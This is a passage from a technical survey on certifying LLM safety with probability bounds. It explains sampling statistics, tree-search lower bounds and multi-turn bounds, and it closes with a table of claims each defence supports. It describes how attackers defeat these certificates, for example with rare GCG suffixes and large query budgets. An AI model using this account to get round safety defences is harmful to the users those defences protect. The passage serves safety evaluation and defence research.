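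### Bounding a probability

*Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the space of all prompts is so large that some will always produce a biased answer. It therefore proposes asking how probable such an answer is for random prompts, rather than trying to cover every prompt. Unlike a smoothing certificate, a bound on this probability can apply to the model people use, without extra computation per answer.

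In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) start with a set of prompts that differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender. They add a random prefix to each prompt, collect the answers and use a detector to decide whether differences between the answers amount to bias. They use three distributions of prefixes: random token sequences, mixtures of human-written jailbreaks, and jailbreaks with noise added to their embeddings. The embedding noise causes no difficulty here because it only has to produce samples, so nobody needs to know how much the noisy copies of two prompts overlap.

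*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to conversations with a method called C³LLM. The method arranges questions about dangerous subjects in a graph that links questions with similar meanings, then draws random sequences of questions from it. The tests covered models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier, and ChatGPT judged which answers were catastrophic. The similarity measure is useful here without having to satisfy any axioms. If it wrongly links two questions, some conversations become more likely than they should be, but the bound for the resulting distribution remains valid. *Lumos* (2025) provides a programming language for specifying such distributions, so that anyone can sample from the distribution a certificate refers to.

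The statistics are those that smoothing uses to estimate p_A. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer in 5 of 1,000 random conversations. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every failure rate that is compatible with this count, and at 95% confidence it runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. If there are no harmful answers in n conversations, the lower end is zero and the upper end is

1 − 0.025^(1/n).

The 0.025 comes from splitting the interval's 5% error probability between its two ends. An upper end of 0.1% requires about 3,700 conversations without a harmful answer, and an upper end of one in a million requires about 3.7 million. A one-sided bound requires somewhat fewer. The sampled conversations must be independent, and the judge's mistakes carry over to the result, as they do when a judge groups free-form answers.

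The bound is loose when there are few samples. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and consider only the randomness in the model's answer. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per test, sampling found no harmful answers, yet the upper bounds on the probability of one ranged from 3.8% to 28.4% at 95% confidence. An upper bound of 26.4%, the most common value for one of the prompts, corresponds to 12 sampled answers.

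The main contribution is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer that doesn't depend on luck in sampling. A language model's possible answers form a tree, in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. The method searches the branches that look most likely to become harmful. When the judge labels a partial answer harmful, the method adds the probability of reaching that point to a running total and stops following the branch. It can stop there because the judge is required to label every continuation of a harmful answer harmful too. Even if the search is poor, the total can never exceed the true probability, because it only counts branches the search has found.

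For one harmful request to Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, at a temperature of 1, the lower bound on the rate of harmful answers was about 4 in 10 million, and the upper bound from sampling was 5.2%. The true rate could lie anywhere in that range, which spans five orders of magnitude. The test counted an answer as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms, so a refusal that mentioned a term would also count. A positive lower bound proves that the model can give an answer that this test counts as harmful. A deployer needs the upper bound to claim that a model is safe, and the tree search does not improve that bound. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions over prompts to future work.

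Bounds for single messages weaken quickly over a conversation. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.99 whatever came before, ten turns are safe with probability at least 0.90 and fifty with at least 0.60. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this by grouping the states of a conversation into modes in an embedding space, then bounding the risk within each mode and in the transitions between them. The method requires an existing certificate for single turns.

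### Prompts that an attacker chooses

How much protection such a bound gives against an attacker depends on how far the attacker's prompts differ from the certified distribution. Let P be the certified distribution, with a failure rate of at most u, and let Q be the distribution of the attacker's prompts. If Q gives no prompt more than r times the probability that P gives it, then

failure rate under Q ≤ r·u.

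If u is 0.1% and r is 10, at most 1% of the attacker's prompts succeed. This protects against moderate shifts, such as a day when users ask ten times as many chemistry questions as usual.

The bound gives no protection against an attacker who has found one prompt that works and sends only that prompt. If the prompt has a probability of one in a billion under P, r is a billion and the bound is far above 1. If P never produces the prompt, r is infinite. The random token prefixes of Chaudhary and colleagues are an extreme case, because a particular 20-token GCG suffix has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under uniform sampling from a vocabulary of 100,000. The certificate could therefore correctly give a very low probability of failure for a model on which GCG always succeeds.

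An attacker can find rare failures just by trying enough prompts. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an attacker who draws 1,000 independent prompts from the certified distribution has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. According to Robey and colleagues, GCG by default makes about 256,000 queries for a single suffix. That many random draws would have a 92% chance of finding a failure even if only one prompt in 100,000 failed, and GCG's search is much better directed than random draws.

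A failure rate of 0.1% could also mean that one prompt in a thousand fails every time, and an attacker who finds such a prompt can use it indefinitely.

### What a deployer may claim

The table lists the main guarantees and the claims their proofs support. The sizes come from the published experiments or, where there is no fixed size, from the examples above.

| Guarantee | What it covers | What it assumes | Typical size | What a deployer may claim |
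|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word deletion with voting | Every text within a number of word edits | Independent noisy copies | Under 1 to about 12 words on average, depending on the task | With 95% confidence, no change of up to this many words alters the smoothed classifier's answer to this text. |
| Synonym noise (SAFER) | Any number of swaps from a fixed table | Attackers keep to the table | Every word of the text | No combination of the listed synonyms alters the answer to this text, up to the stated sampling error. |
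| Gaussian noise on token embeddings | Token sequences of equal length within a distance | Attackers make small moves in this model's embedding space | About 5 of a word's 50 nearest neighbours | No sequence within this distance alters the answer, up to the stated sampling error. |
| SmoothLLM | Suffixes that fail after k character changes | Each suffix has this property | k from 2 to 8 in published calculations | If a suffix has this property, one attempt fails with the calculated probability. |
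| SmoothLLM with fitted ε | Attacks like those measured | Average success rates hold for each suffix | k = 6 and ε = 0.05 for GCG on Llama 2 | We expect the attacks we tested to fail about this often. |
| Erase-and-check | Every added suffix of up to d tokens | The filter flags the request alone | 20 tokens | If our filter flags a request, no suffix of up to 20 tokens gets it accepted. |
| Sampled prompts or conversations | Random draws from a stated distribution | Independent draws and a reliable judge | Under 0.1% after about 3,700 draws without a failure | With 95% confidence, fewer than one in 1,000 draws from this distribution leads to a harmful answer. |
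| Sampled answers to one prompt | Random answers to that prompt | Unchanged sampling settings and a reliable judge | Upper bounds of 4% to 28% from 1,000 tokens | With 95% confidence, this prompt leads to a harmful answer no more often than the bound. |
| Paraphrasing with voting | No proven neighbourhood | None that yields a proof | None | These named attacks succeeded this often in our tests. |
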